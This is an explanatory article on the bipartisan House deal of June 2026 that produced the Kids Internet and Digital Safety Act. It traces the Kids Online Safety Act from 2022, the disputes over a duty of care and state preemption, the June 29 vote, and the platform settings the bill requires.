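# The June 2026 House Deal on the Kids Online Safety Act

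## The Kids Online Safety Act before June 2026

On June 22, 2026, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, its senior Democrat, agreed on a package of children's online safety measures, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act, H.R. 7757). The package draws on fourteen measures, which the committee's Democrats listed in *Chairman Guthrie and Ranking Member Pallone Announce Agreement on Bipartisan Kids' Safety* (2026). One is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Senators Marsha Blackburn, Republican of Tennessee, and Richard Blumenthal, Democrat of Connecticut, have been trying to pass since 2022. Both senators rejected the House version because it has no duty of care, which would legally require companies to take reasonable care to prevent or reduce listed harms and make them liable if they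 failed to. In *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), released by Blackburn's office, they said dropping the duty would only preserve the status quo.

KOSA is about how social media and similar services treat users under 17. The main federal law on children online, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), is narrower. It gives parents control over the personal information that websites collect from children under 13, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces it. COPPA has no rules on who may message a 14-year-old or what a video app plays next.

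For a bill to become federal law, the House and the Senate must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. A committee usually considers the bill first in a drafting session called a markup, then reports it to the full chamber. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide which bills get a floor vote, so even a bill with many supporters can wait indefinitely. Unfinished bills expire when a two-year Congress ends, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them under new numbers, as Blackburn and Blumenthal have done twice.

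Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican who sponsored KOSA in the House, chairs the Energy and Commerce subcommittee that handles consumer protection. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, where Blackburn's bill has to begin. These posts pass to Democrats in January 2027 because the party won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Blackburn won election as governor of Tennessee and must resign her Senate seat, according to the Associated Press' *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee* (2026).

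### The bill of 2022

Senators Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the first KOSA on February 16, 2022, when he chaired the Senate's consumer protection subcommittee and she was its senior Republican. They had held five hearings there on social media companies and children, according to Blackburn's office in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Introduce Comprehensive Kids' Online Safety Legislation* (2022). Those hearings helped prompt the bill, as did internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked to the *Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper used them to report on the harm Instagram can do to teenagers, as Malwarebytes recounted in *US senators introduce the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA)* (2022).

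In *The Kids Online Safety Act of 2022*, their one-page case for the bill, Blumenthal and Blackburn (2022) pointed out that suicides and hospital admissions for self-harm had doubled among younger teenage girls within a decade. They claimed only that social media platforms "play a role" in the crisis. The doubling alone can't establish that, because much else changed for teenagers over the same years. The senators relied on their hearings, academic research and families' accounts for the link to social media.

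The U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2022) covered any commercial app or online service that minors (anyone aged 16 or younger) use or are reasonably likely to use. Much of the bill concerned settings. Platforms would have to let minors limit contact from strangers, hide their personal data, opt out of recommendations based on that data, and limit features that prolong use, such as autoplay, notifications and rewards for time spent. These controls would default to the strongest setting available, but minors could change them, for example by turning autoplay on.

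Parents would get tools, also on by default, to manage a child's privacy settings, restrict purchases and track time on the platform. The platform would have to tell the child when the tools were on. The bill also called for a yearly public report based on an independent audit, and for researchers to get access to company data.

The defaults applied to any user whom the platform "knows or reasonably believes to be a minor." This phrase is a knowledge standard, the rule that decides when a company counts as knowing that a user is a minor. Under the strictest version, "actual knowledge," a company has no special duties to a user whose age it has never learned. Looser versions also cover a company that ignored good evidence that a user was a minor. Senators and representatives have rewritten the phrase in almost every later draft, and a small change in it can affect whether the law protects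 a large number of teenagers.

The bill would also impose a duty of care, requiring platforms to act in a minor's best interests and to "prevent and mitigate" heightened risks of harm. The listed harms included the promotion of suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse; addiction-like use; bullying; sexual exploitation; the marketing of drugs, alcohol and gambling; and deceptive marketing.

This duty differs from the rules about settings. A regulator can check whether a company has built a switch for autoplay, but nobody can inspect its efforts against eating disorders in the same way. The company has to decide what reasonable care involves, and an enforcer judges afterwards whether it did enough. Supporters liken the duty to the safety standards for cars and toaster ovens, as in a June 2026 floor speech in the Congressional Record (2026). The comparison is limited because a toaster standard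 generally specifies the tests a toaster has to pass.

The 2022 bill had 13 cosponsors, six Democrats and seven Republicans. The Commerce Committee reported it to the full Senate on December 15, 2022, according to ProPublica's bill tracker entry, *Kids Online Safety Act*, but it went no further before that Congress ended.

### The Senate vote of July 2024

Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced the bill in May 2023 and repeatedly redrafted the duty of care over the next year. The original duty covered risks from "materials on, or engagement with, the platform." That wording included the posts themselves, which left the bill open to the objection that companies would delete lawful speech to avoid liability. The 2023 text, which the website Bill Sponsor reproduces, called for reasonable measures in the "design and operation" of products and tied the mental health harms to "evidence-informed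 medical information." By mid-2024 the duty was to use reasonable care in creating and implementing "any design feature," as Miller (2024) reported in *Child Online Safety Law Clears the US Senate*.

The 2024 wording shifted the bill's target from what users post to how the product works. Under the first wording, for example, a company had to address the risk of a video that glorifies starvation merely being on its platform, whereas under the 2024 wording the issue is whether autoplay or the recommendation system pushed the video to a 13-year-old. Critics doubted that content and design could be separated so neatly, because a recommendation system works by choosing content.

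The redrafting won votes. By February 15, 2024, the bill had 64 cosponsors, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office in *Growing Momentum For The Kids Online Safety Act* (2024). Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes. On July 25 senators voted 86 to 1 to end debate, and on July 30 they passed the bill 91 to 3, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. They passed it as a package with COPPA 2.0, a proposed update of the 1998 law that would extend privacy protection to teenagers and ban advertising targeted at them. These were the first bills to curb social media platforms to pass either chamber in more than two decades, according to Roll Call's *Senate passes kids online safety package* (2024).

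Republicans Rand Paul and Mike Lee and Democrat Ron Wyden cast the three votes against the bill. Millar and Marshall, two lawyers who follow consumer protection, attributed the senators' opposition to fears of censorship and of sweeping, unspecified responsibilities for platforms. Jalonick and Ortutay (2024) reported in *Senate passes bill to protect kids online and make tech companies accountable* that Wyden worried more specifically that LGBTQ teenagers would lose access to health information and that the law would expose encrypted services to lawsuits.

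The technology industry was split over the bill. Microsoft, X and Snap backed it, while NetChoice, a trade group whose members include X and Snap, attacked it. Meta said it would prefer a law requiring app stores to get a parent's approval before a teenager downloads an app, which would make Apple and Google responsible for getting that approval. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) compared the bill to book bans. Major LGBTQ organizations had dropped their opposition after earlier revisions, though some advocacy groups still shared Wyden's fear.

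### Why the House did not vote

The House's Republican leaders, Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise, did not want the Senate's text. They thought the duty of care went too far, and they saw conflicts with recent court rulings and state efforts, according to Axios' *Pressure is high on kids' online safety bills as House stalemates* (2024). Some Democrats also had concerns about the duty of care.

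In September 2024 the Energy and Commerce Committee, chaired by Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican who wanted a bill, took it up anyway. Her Republican colleagues substituted new language that members had received only the evening before. Bloomberg Law, citing unnamed Republican aides, reported that Scalise had signaled he would block a floor vote unless key provisions changed, and that he had obtained a much narrower duty of care. It would cover only material promoting "inherently dangerous acts" likely to cause death, serious bodily harm or serious emotional disturbance. It would also bind only "high-impact" companies, with $2.5 billion in annual revenue or 150 million monthly users, as EDUCAUSE, a higher education technology association, explained in *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*. Democrats said this gutted the bill. The committee approved it, but Scalise still didn't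 endorse it. He objected to FTC enforcement and to any duty of care for what platforms recommend to children.

Pallone also opposed KOSA, arguing that LGBTQ children could lose access to "helpful and even life-saving content," while conservatives in the House Freedom Caucus expected platforms to suppress anti-abortion posts. Lobbyists appealed to both fears. Bloomberg Law describes a memo for Republicans about anti-abortion speech and a letter from Democratic lobbyists about LGBTQ content. The fears are compatible because, if the law lets an agency judge which recommendations harm children, each party has reason to worry about what the agency will do when the other party runs it.

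The competing explanation is campaign money. Scalise had raised $198,000 since 2011 from the political action committees of Amazon, Google and Meta. Pallone had raised more than $88,500 since 2015 from the committees of those companies and the trade group TechNet. Pallone's spokesman said the donations had played no part, and Scalise's said he was addressing colleagues' legitimate concerns. The sums don't show whether the donations influenced either man. The ACLU and the Freedom Caucus, which rarely agree, had both raised the concern about censorship.

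In early December 2024, Blackburn and Blumenthal announced further changes to the bill, which they had negotiated with X. Anxiety and depression would now count as harms only where a patient has "objectively verifiable and clinically diagnosable symptoms" related to compulsive use, and officials could not use the law to punish viewpoints. Elon Musk, X's owner, and Donald Trump Jr. endorsed the changes, according to The Washington Times (2024). In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published, six senators, including Cruz, had asked House leaders for a vote before the end of the year.

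Johnson declined. He told reporters that the requirements might be "overbroad" and could lead the government to censor conservative voices, and that he wanted to work on the bill after Trump took office. He was "very optimistic" about passing it early in 2025 with Republican majorities, Bloomberg reported in *House Speaker Mike Johnson Signals Delaying Action on Kids Online Safety Act* (2024). Negotiators left the package out of the year-end spending bill, and it died when that Congress ended in January.

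### 2025: S. 1748 and a separate House draft

On May 14, 2025, Blackburn introduced KOSA for the third time, as S. 1748. Her first cosponsors were Blumenthal and the Senate's party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. In her floor speech, printed in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2025), she said that the duty of care would apply only to "product features like algorithms, not content." Apple announced its support the same day. The text kept the viewpoint protection from the talks with X and otherwise stayed close to what the Senate had passed. The bill went to Cruz's committee, which held no markup on it that year, although Cruz had recently urged the House to act quickly.

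House Republicans were meanwhile writing their own version of the bill. Trump's return had removed the fear of a Democratic FTC, at least temporarily, but the objection to a duty of care remained. In October 2025, Bloomberg Government reported in *House GOP Kids Online Safety Bill to Face Hurdles With Advocates* that Energy and Commerce Republicans were preparing a version meant to settle the constitutional doubts. Bilirakis's subcommittee held a hearing on it on December 2.

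The Bilirakis draft, soon numbered H.R. 6484, replaced the duty of care with a requirement that platforms have "reasonable" policies and procedures against certain harms. It cut the list of harms to four: threats of physical violence, sexual exploitation, drug sales and financial harm from deceptive practices. It dropped eating disorders, suicide, depression and anxiety. Bilirakis had sponsored the House bill with a duty of care in the previous Congress, but he now argued that "a law that gets struck down in court does not protect a child," as Roll Call reported in *House online safety bills take narrower approach than Senate* (2025).

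Bilirakis had in mind a case from earlier in 2025, in which NetChoice sued and a federal district court in California blocked a state law requiring platforms to design their services to suit children's ages. The ruling was a warning, but it came from a single trial court and concerned a different statute. Two Supreme Court decisions that year pointed the other way. The Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check ages, and it declined to block a Mississippi law on age checks and parental consent for social media. It was uncertain whether the courts would strike down KOSA's duty of care, and Bilirakis chose the cautious approach.

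The hearing also opened a dispute over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A preemptive statute can set a floor, a federal minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling that they may not. Several of the House bills would have displaced any state law that "relates to" their subject, even if it did not conflict with the federal rule, so stricter state protections would have been overridden along with weaker ones. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association wanted a single national rule instead of differing state laws. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that children would lose protections they already had. Democrats sided with Ruane, and at least one Republican, Cliff Bentz of Oregon, asked the witnesses about Congress setting a ceiling instead of a floor.

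On December 11, 2025, the subcommittee voted 13 to 10 to send H.R. 6484 to the full committee (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2025). The vote split along party lines, with Republicans in favor. Pallone and Kathy Castor of Florida were among the Democrats who voted against it. Six months later, both joined Guthrie and Bilirakis in welcoming the House's passage of a revised KIDS Act (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *E&C Leaders Celebrate House Passage of KIDS Act*, 2026).

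## How the two parties reached agreement

Guthrie introduced the KIDS Act on March 3, 2026, less than three months after Bilirakis's subcommittee had approved its draft of KOSA. The House referred the bill to Guthrie's committee and the Judiciary Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act*, official record, 2026).

Guthrie put 12 measures on children and the internet into one bill instead of sending KOSA to the floor alone. A package needs only one floor vote, and every member with a measure in it has a reason to want that vote. But a member who dislikes one part has to accept or reject the whole package, and the committee's Democrats opposed it in March.

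### The Republican bill of March

The committee approved the package that month with only Republican votes, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). Democrats still objected to preemption, arguing that the bill would override too many state laws without setting a sufficient federal standard.

The more serious complaint was that the federal standard was weak, because a strong national rule would leave few children worse off. Like Bilirakis's draft, the March bill had no duty of care and left several mental health harms off its list. A state with tougher rules on the promotion of eating disorders, for example, might have lost them and received nothing comparable. State legislators and attorneys general also criticized the House approach, according to *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard,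 2026).

The parties also had yet to agree on privacy. House Republicans had their own version of COPPA 2.0, separate from the KIDS Act, and the Senate had just passed a different one. In March, the committee postponed action on the House version. Guthrie attributed the delay to progress in ongoing bipartisan talks.

The two privacy bills differed in how far they loosened the 1998 law's actual knowledge standard. The Senate bill added knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances." Under the House bill, Roll Call reported, smaller companies would keep the actual knowledge rule, and larger ones would also be responsible if they willfully disregarded information that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that a user was a child or teenager.

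Guthrie had enough votes to get the package out of committee, but he had reasons to want Democratic support before it reached the floor. Bernard suggests that Guthrie and Pallone may have wanted a shared text either on principle or as protection against lobbying by technology companies, since the Republican majority was so thin that a few defections could defeat a party-line bill. The second motive would fit what happened to KOSA in 2024, when lobbyists made a separate argument to each party.

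### What changed by June

The talks lasted for months, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On June 22, Guthrie and Pallone announced that they had "found common ground." A person close to the negotiations told Roll Call that the new version would protect children's data and turn the preemption clause into a federal floor, both in response to Democratic concerns. It would also create a registry of data brokers, companies that sell personal data they did not collect directly from the people concerned.

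The table below compares the March text, as Bernard describes it, with the text that the House passed on June 29.

| Issue | March text | Text passed on June 29 | Who had pressed for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge standard in House KOSA | Actual knowledge or willful disregard | Knew or should have known | Safety advocates |
| State laws | Displaced state laws on similar ground, including stricter ones | Displaces only conflicting laws; states may protect minors more | Committee Democrats, state officials and safety advocates |
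| COPPA 2.0 | Not in the package | In the package | Both parties wanted an update; Pallone pressed for limits on data collection |
| Data broker registration | Not in the package | Brokers that sell minors' data must register with the FTC | Democrats, to judge by Pallone's floor speech |
| Duty of care | Absent | Absent | The Senate sponsors, some House Democrats and many parents |

Adding COPPA 2.0 and the data broker registry increased the package from 12 measures to 14. Guthrie credited Pallone more for the privacy measures than for any other part of the package. On the House floor, he thanked Pallone for the data protections and called them "a big part of the negotiations" (Congressional Record, 2026). Two Republicans, Laurel Lee of Florida and Tim Walberg of Michigan, led COPPA 2.0 in the House, so the bill was not simply a Democratic demand.

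The negotiators settled on a knowledge standard of "should have known" for companies of every size, rather than the Senate's formula for COPPA 2.0 or the Republicans' two tiers. In the passed text, that standard also covers House KOSA, the video game rules and the chatbot rules. The ban on market research on minors and the data broker registry, two smaller parts of the package, kept the March standard of willful disregard. Violations of those two would probably be harder to prove, according to the Congressional Research Service's legal summary, *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). An enforcer would likely have to show that a company believed a user was probably a minor and took deliberate steps to avoid finding out.

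Republicans kept a duty of care out of the June text. It requires "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against the same four kinds of harm as before, and a separate clause rules out reading that requirement as a duty of care. Pallone told parents who wanted more that states could still pass and enforce their own duties of care. Democrats in effect accepted a federal law without the duty in exchange for the states' freedom to impose one.

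The benefit of that freedom depends on where a child lives. Teenagers in states with strict laws would keep those protections on top of the federal rules, while others would have only the federal rules. Still, for anyone who wanted a duty of care, the deal was a large improvement on the March bill, which put even state duty-of-care laws at risk.

House leaders and the White House may also have made a bargain outside the bill's text. Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* that House leaders expected White House support for the compromise, "possibly in exchange for future support of preemptive AI legislation." The KIDS Act itself contains no evidence of such a promise. It has no AI preemption, and its chatbot rules set a federal floor, so states could pass stricter ones.

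### The text changed again before the vote

The bill's wording changed after the announcement. The June 22 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026), is time-stamped 1:34 p.m. Its heading shows that leaders already planned to use suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. They released a revised version on Friday, June 26, and the House passed that text on Monday, June 29. The two versions differ in several ways that affect how strict the law would be.

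Two of the changes tighten the rules for platforms. Under the June 22 draft, a platform's policies against the four harms were to be appropriate to its size and complexity and to the "technical feasibility" of addressing the harms. The passed version keeps size and complexity but drops feasibility. A company could still argue that a policy was unreasonable because nobody knew how to carry it out, but it would no longer have an explicit basis in the statute for that argument.

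The other tightened provision covers design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The June 22 draft would have given minors controls to limit features that "result in" compulsive usage, while the passed text covers features that "encourage" it. The bill defines compulsive usage narrowly, as persistent and repetitive use that substantially limits a major life activity, such as sleeping or learning. An enforcer might have had to prove under the draft that autoplay had caused a minor's compulsive usage. Under the passed text, it should be enough to show that autoplay pushes users toward such usage, which a company's own product tests might reveal.

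The passed text also dropped a consent requirement. The June 22 draft told platforms to inform parents about the safeguards and parental tools and to obtain "verifiable consent" to them, while the passed text requires only that platforms inform parents. The draft had seemed to require a parent's permission before a platform could protect a child. Dropping the requirement also spares platforms from verifying consent for every user they know to be under 17, which would have meant collecting more personal data. The separate consent rules in COPPA 2.0 remain.

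Negotiators also deleted a clause providing that nothing in the bill could require a company to build a feature for the purpose of weakening encryption or other security controls. They kept two related clauses, one providing that the bill does not require anyone to decrypt users' messages and the other that it does not rule out any form of encryption. House KOSA also has its own protection for encrypted messages. Encryption therefore still has considerable protection, but the deleted clause was the only general one that mentioned other security controls. Separately, negotiators added a line clarifying that the bill does not interfere with companies' existing duty to report child sexual abuse material.

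The wording on state laws changed too. The earlier draft repeated its federal floor in the parts on pornography sites, social media, video games and chatbots, and again in COPPA 2.0. The passed version has one clause for the whole act and a matching one for COPPA. Both clauses add express protection for state contract, tort and product liability law. Many of the lawsuits against social media companies are based on tort law, which lets people sue over injuries, and product liability law.

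Under an identical provision in both documents, anyone challenging the act's constitutionality would have to sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Opponents of the bill might have wanted this provision removed. NetChoice won its 2025 case against California's design law in a federal court in that state, but it could not challenge the KIDS Act there.

Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported the changes to feasibility, compulsive use, consent and security tools, but not who had asked for each one. The first two address the complaint that the bill was too easy on platforms. They came after Pallone had endorsed the deal, so they may have been meant to win over other Democrats, since leaders would need many Democratic votes to pass the bill.

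### Meta's request for immunity

The new protection for tort and product liability law appeared within ten days of a June 19 Reuters report that Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, had lobbied Congress for the opposite, legal immunity from claims that its products harm children. The report, which Insurance Journal (2026) carried, relied on a person familiar with the matter and on proposed legislative language that Reuters had reviewed.

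The proposal would have made online companies "immune from suit or liability," according to text quoted in Fox Business' *Meta lobbies Congress for immunity from lawsuits alleging online harm to children*. TechSpot reported that it concerned state-level claims involving users under 18. Meta faced thousands of lawsuits from young users and their families. Earlier in the year, Meta and Google's YouTube had lost the first of these cases to reach trial, with combined damages of $6 million, and both companies planned to appeal. Although that sum is trivial for either company, similar verdicts in thousands of cases would add up to a substantial amount.

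Reuters tied the proposal to the Senate's KOSA. Its reporting is good evidence that Meta asked Congress for immunity in that bill, but not that Meta asked Guthrie or Pallone to put immunity into the KIDS Act, or that either of them considered it. Lawmakers had given no sign that they would adopt the language. The KIDS Act contains no such immunity, and Pallone told the House that he intended existing lawsuits to continue. Given the timing, negotiators may have written the tort clause in response to the Reuters story, but nobody involved has said so publicly, and state attorneys general and safety advocates had been asking for stronger protection of state law since the spring.

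Meta also publicly dropped its opposition to the Senate bill on June 16, according to the campaign group Fight for the Future, which was quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*. The group, which opposes KOSA, linked the reversal to reports that the White House was combining the bill with AI preemption and the App Store Accountability Act, both of which Meta had lobbied for. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group that supports KOSA, similarly said in Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026) that Meta was "fine with a duty of care" if it got something in return.

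If these accounts are right, Meta had mixed interests in the House bill. The KIDS Act would spare it a federal duty of care, but the bill included neither AI preemption nor the app store measure, and it protected the kind of lawsuit that Meta wanted to stop. Meta spent $26.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and nearly $6 million in the second quarter of 2026, more than any other technology company, and online child safety was among its priorities. But these totals can't show which interest weighed more, because they cover all of Meta's lobbying and Axios did not give a separate figure for the KIDS Act.

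### The vote of June 29

The House usually debates a major bill under terms that its Rules Committee sets for that bill, including which amendments members may offer, and passes it by a simple majority. Suspension of the rules bypasses the committee. Debate lasts at most 40 minutes, members can't offer floor amendments, and the bill needs two-thirds of the votes cast. Leaders mostly use the procedure for uncontroversial business, such as the bill to name a post office in Tustin, California, that came up directly before the KIDS Act on June 29.

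Other members cannot offer amendments under suspension of the rules, but the motion to suspend can itself include changes. Guthrie's motion replaced the entire March bill with the negotiated text, so members could only accept or reject the deal. A Democrat who wanted to add a duty of care could not force a vote on it. Under the ordinary procedure, leaders could probably also have prevented that vote by having the Rules Committee exclude the amendment, but they would have had to do so openly.

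Ten members spoke, five from each party, and all ten supported the bill. The Democrats acknowledged its limits. Jennifer McClellan of Virginia said the package did not include everything they wanted but was a critical first step. Kim Schrier of Washington, a pediatrician, said she was still calling for a duty of care and hoped negotiations with the Senate would produce more. She voted for the bill partly to get to those negotiations.

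Lori Trahan of Massachusetts went further toward the Republican position. She praised the protections as "built to last" and contrasted them with ones that a court would strike down the day they took effect. Bilirakis had made the same case in December. Trahan's speech suggests that by June at least some Democrats saw the narrower text as a legal advantage as well as a concession.

Some of the bill's supporters described it inaccurately. Bilirakis told the House that KOSA focuses on risks including "eating disorders, and self-harm content," but neither is among the four harms that platforms' policies must address. Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa said her measure would ban market research on children under 13 and require parental consent for teenagers. But the text bans most such research on any user whom the platform knows to be under 17, with no exception for parental consent. Both members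 may have been describing earlier drafts. The errors are a reason to rely on the bill's text rather than the speeches, especially since the final version had been public for only three days.

After the debate, the presiding member called for a voice vote on the motion and declared that two-thirds had voted in favor. Although his side had won, Guthrie demanded a recorded vote, which the House took that evening. The bill passed 267 to 117, Roll Call reported.

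Members cast 384 votes, and the bill needed two-thirds of them, or 256. It received 267, so it would still have passed if 11 supporters had voted no instead, but not if 12 had. The other 51 of the House's 435 seats were either vacant or held by members who did not vote. If 17 more members had voted no, the bill would have needed 268 of 401 votes and failed by one. Under the ordinary procedure, it would have needed only 193 of the 384 votes, 74 fewer than it received.

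The two-thirds requirement also gave Democrats much of their bargaining power. Republicans held only slightly more than half of the seats, so they could not have reached the required 256 votes on their own. Several dozen of the 267 votes in favor must have come from Democrats. The March bill, which no committee Democrat had supported, would have had little chance under this procedure.

None of the 117 members who voted no spoke in the floor debate, so their reasons aren't recorded there. Critics outside the House had objected to the bill for two different reasons. Safety advocates thought it was too weak without a duty of care, and two Democratic senators, Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell of Washington, had urged opposition to it on the Friday before the vote. Free speech groups thought it gave the government too much power. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression,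 a civil liberties group, said it would let officials "reshape the internet as we know it." Either argument could have led a member to vote no, so the 117 can't be counted as votes for a stronger bill.

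## What the House version requires of social media platforms

House KOSA is sections 211 to 221 of the KIDS Act, and section 201 sets out which services it regulates. The Congressional Record printed the full text as passed. The duties would start one year after the bill became law, and the first outside audit would be due within six months of that.

### Which services the bill covers

A service is a covered platform only if it meets all five requirements in the table below. The table also shows how they apply to four familiar kinds of service.

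| Requirement | Video-sharing app | Private messaging app | News site with comments | Film and TV streaming service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public can use it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Users can search for one another by username, and follow or similarly reach one another | Yes | Depends on the app | Usually no | Usually no |
| Its primary purpose is sharing and viewing what users post | Yes | Arguable | No | No |
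| It uses a design feature to promote engagement | Yes | Usually, since notifications count | Usually | Yes, such as autoplay |
| It uses personal information for advertising, marketing or recommendations | Yes | Depends on the app | Usually | Usually |
| Covered? | Yes | Often not | No | No |

The primary purpose requirement excludes the most services. A news site with reader comments would not be covered, because it exists to publish its own articles. House KOSA also would not apply to a streaming service that autoplays episodes for a 14-year-old and recommends series based on her viewing history, because the shows come from studios. It would cover a video-sharing app that did the same with users' clips.

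Messaging apps are the hardest to classify. The bill doesn't define "user-generated content," so the term could include private messages. But an app whose users find each other by phone number, and which has no advertising or recommendations, would not meet two of the definition's other requirements. Snapchat probably meets the definition because it combines private messages with public videos and advertising, although its lawyers could argue that its primary purpose is private conversation. The Congressional Research Service noted in August that some of the messaging apps, video games and streaming services named in the Senate bill might fall outside the House definition. A separate part of the KIDS Act covers video games.

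The definitions are also slightly circular. A platform is covered only if it uses a design feature, and the bill defines a design feature as part of a covered platform that increases minors' use of it. A court would probably disregard the circularity.

The text of KOSA has no size threshold, although Bilirakis told the House that it sets obligations for "large online platforms." The duty of care in the 2024 House draft did have one. The current bill would cover a small hobby forum that had searchable profiles people can follow, push alerts and personalized advertising. The forum could have simpler policies than Instagram, because the bill lets policies vary with a platform's size and complexity, but it would still have to pay for a yearly outside audit.

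### Policies against four harms

Section 213 requires platforms to have policies that address violent threats, sexual exploitation, drugs and other restricted products, and financial deception. This list is shorter than the Senate's, and some of its four categories cover less than their names suggest.

The bill covers only threats of physical violence that are severe, pervasive or objectively offensive enough to affect a major part of a minor's life, which would exclude most bullying. It defines sexual exploitation by reference to existing federal crimes, chiefly enticement, trafficking and child sexual abuse material, so an adult's leering comment under a 14-year-old's dance video might not qualify. It uses the Controlled Substances Act's definition of "narcotic drug", which includes cocaine and opioids such as fentanyl, but not methamphetamine or ecstasy. A platform with no policy on ecstasy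 dealers could therefore argue that the text doesn't require one.

The policies also don't have to stop a minor from deliberately searching for something. If a 15-year-old searches for a vape brand, the platform may show her the results. But the policies must address accounts that sell vapes to her, because the sale of tobacco products to minors is one of the harms they have to cover.

### Settings for users under 17

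The most detailed duties are in section 214. A platform must give any user it knows to be a minor, or should have known to be one, easy-to-use controls over:

- who can communicate with them, including by direct message;
- whether the platform suggests their profile to adults;
- whether other people can see that they are online;
- design features that encourage compulsive usage;
- the sharing of their location with outside companies;
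- personalized recommendations, with prominent options to opt out altogether or to limit types of content.

Each control must default to the most protective option the platform offers, but the minor can then loosen it. This default is the strongest part of House KOSA because it protects teenagers who never open the settings menu and whose parents don't know about the app.

The rules on location and profile suggestions leave gaps. The location rule applies only to information precise enough to identify both a street and a town, so a company could still share the town alone. The rule on profile suggestions applies when the platform knows, or should have known, that the other user is an adult. A platform could still suggest children's profiles to a 40-year-old man who registered as a 15-year-old if it had no good reason to doubt his age.

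It is less clear whether personalized feeds must be off by default for minors. A fact sheet from Rep. Brett Guthrie's office, *H.R. 7757, The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act*, says the bill prohibits them as the default, and Pallone told the House much the same. That is probably the better reading, since an unpersonalized feed uses less of a minor's data. But the bill describes this control as an option to opt out, which ordinarily implies that the feed is already on. A company could also argue that a personalized feed is safer than a chronological one if it screens out adult material. The bill doesn't count a feed as personalized if it relies solely on a user's language, town or age.

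Platforms must also give minors an option to limit their own time on the platform. The bill puts this option in a separate paragraph, and the default rule applies only to the six controls above, so the time limit can start switched off. The longer section-by-section summary from Rep. Brett Guthrie's office lists it among the safeguards that start at the most protective level, but the bill's text doesn't require that.

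### What parents and teenagers can control

Parents of a minor under 17 would be able to see the child's settings, restrict purchases, and see and limit the time the child spends on the platform, though the limit could not shut the child out completely. They could get an alert when someone new asks to message the child. Parents of a child under 13 could also change the settings themselves and turn off direct messages.

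The parental tools must start at their most protective setting for children under 13, unless a parent had already declined them. The bill sets no such default for 13- to 16-year-olds, so a parent would have to learn that the tools exist and set them up. Platforms must tell parents about the tools, but the bill doesn't explain how to find the parent of a 15-year-old who signed up alone. A platform can satisfy one of its two duties to inform parents by making the efforts that COPPA requires, but the updated COPPA in the same package directs its notices to the teenager instead of a parent from age 14.

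Platforms must tell a minor when a parental tool is in effect, and the bill does not require them to disclose the minor's messages, searches or browsing to parents. A mother could find out that a stranger had asked to message her son, but the platform would not have to show her what the stranger wrote.

Many platforms officially bar children under 13, so the stricter rules for younger children would matter mainly where a platform admits them or should have noticed them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Online Safety Controls* (2026) cites a survey by Jason Nagata and colleagues of 10,092 adolescents aged 11 to 15, in which 63.8% of those under 13 reported using social media. A platform that discovered a 12-year-old user might close the account, which House KOSA does not forbid.

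Teenagers aged 13 to 16 would also get messaging controls taken from a separate House bill, the Safe Messaging for Kids Act. Teenagers could approve or refuse new contacts before exchanging any messages with them, manage a list of approved contacts, block people or groups, hide their profiles, and turn off direct or disappearing messages. The Senate bill has no explicit rules on direct messages.

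The teenager has to activate these controls, which fits awkwardly with the rule that a minor's limits on who can communicate with them must default to the most protective option available. Every covered platform with direct messages would have to let teenagers turn messaging off, so the most protective option is arguably no messages at all. The drafters probably didn't mean that, since they wrote that the user "may activate and manage" the controls. Still, a cautious company might turn messaging off by default for teenagers until a court or the FTC clarified the point.

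Under Section 214, a platform also may not knowingly use a design whose purpose or substantial effect is to obscure or impair the controls, and it may not present them in a way that encourages minors or parents to weaken them. Burying the autoplay switch under five menus could break the ban, as could a nightly prompt asking a 14-year-old whether she wants to hear from more people. Because a "substantial effect" is enough, an enforcer would not need to prove that the company meant to obstruct anyone, but the word "knowingly" would still require evidence of what the company knew. The ban doesn't mention the minor's own time limit, although the bill separately requires that option to be easy to use.

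### Reports, advertising and the yearly audit

Platforms would need a way for anyone, including visitors without an account, to report harm to a minor. They would have to confirm receipt of each report and give a substantive response within 10 days, or as quickly as needed if a child were in imminent danger. The Senate bill allows 21 days for platforms with fewer than 10 million monthly users. People could report any harm related to the platform, so a father could complain about videos promoting anorexia even though the platform would not be required to have a policy against them. The platform would have to answer him, but this section would not require it to remove the videos.

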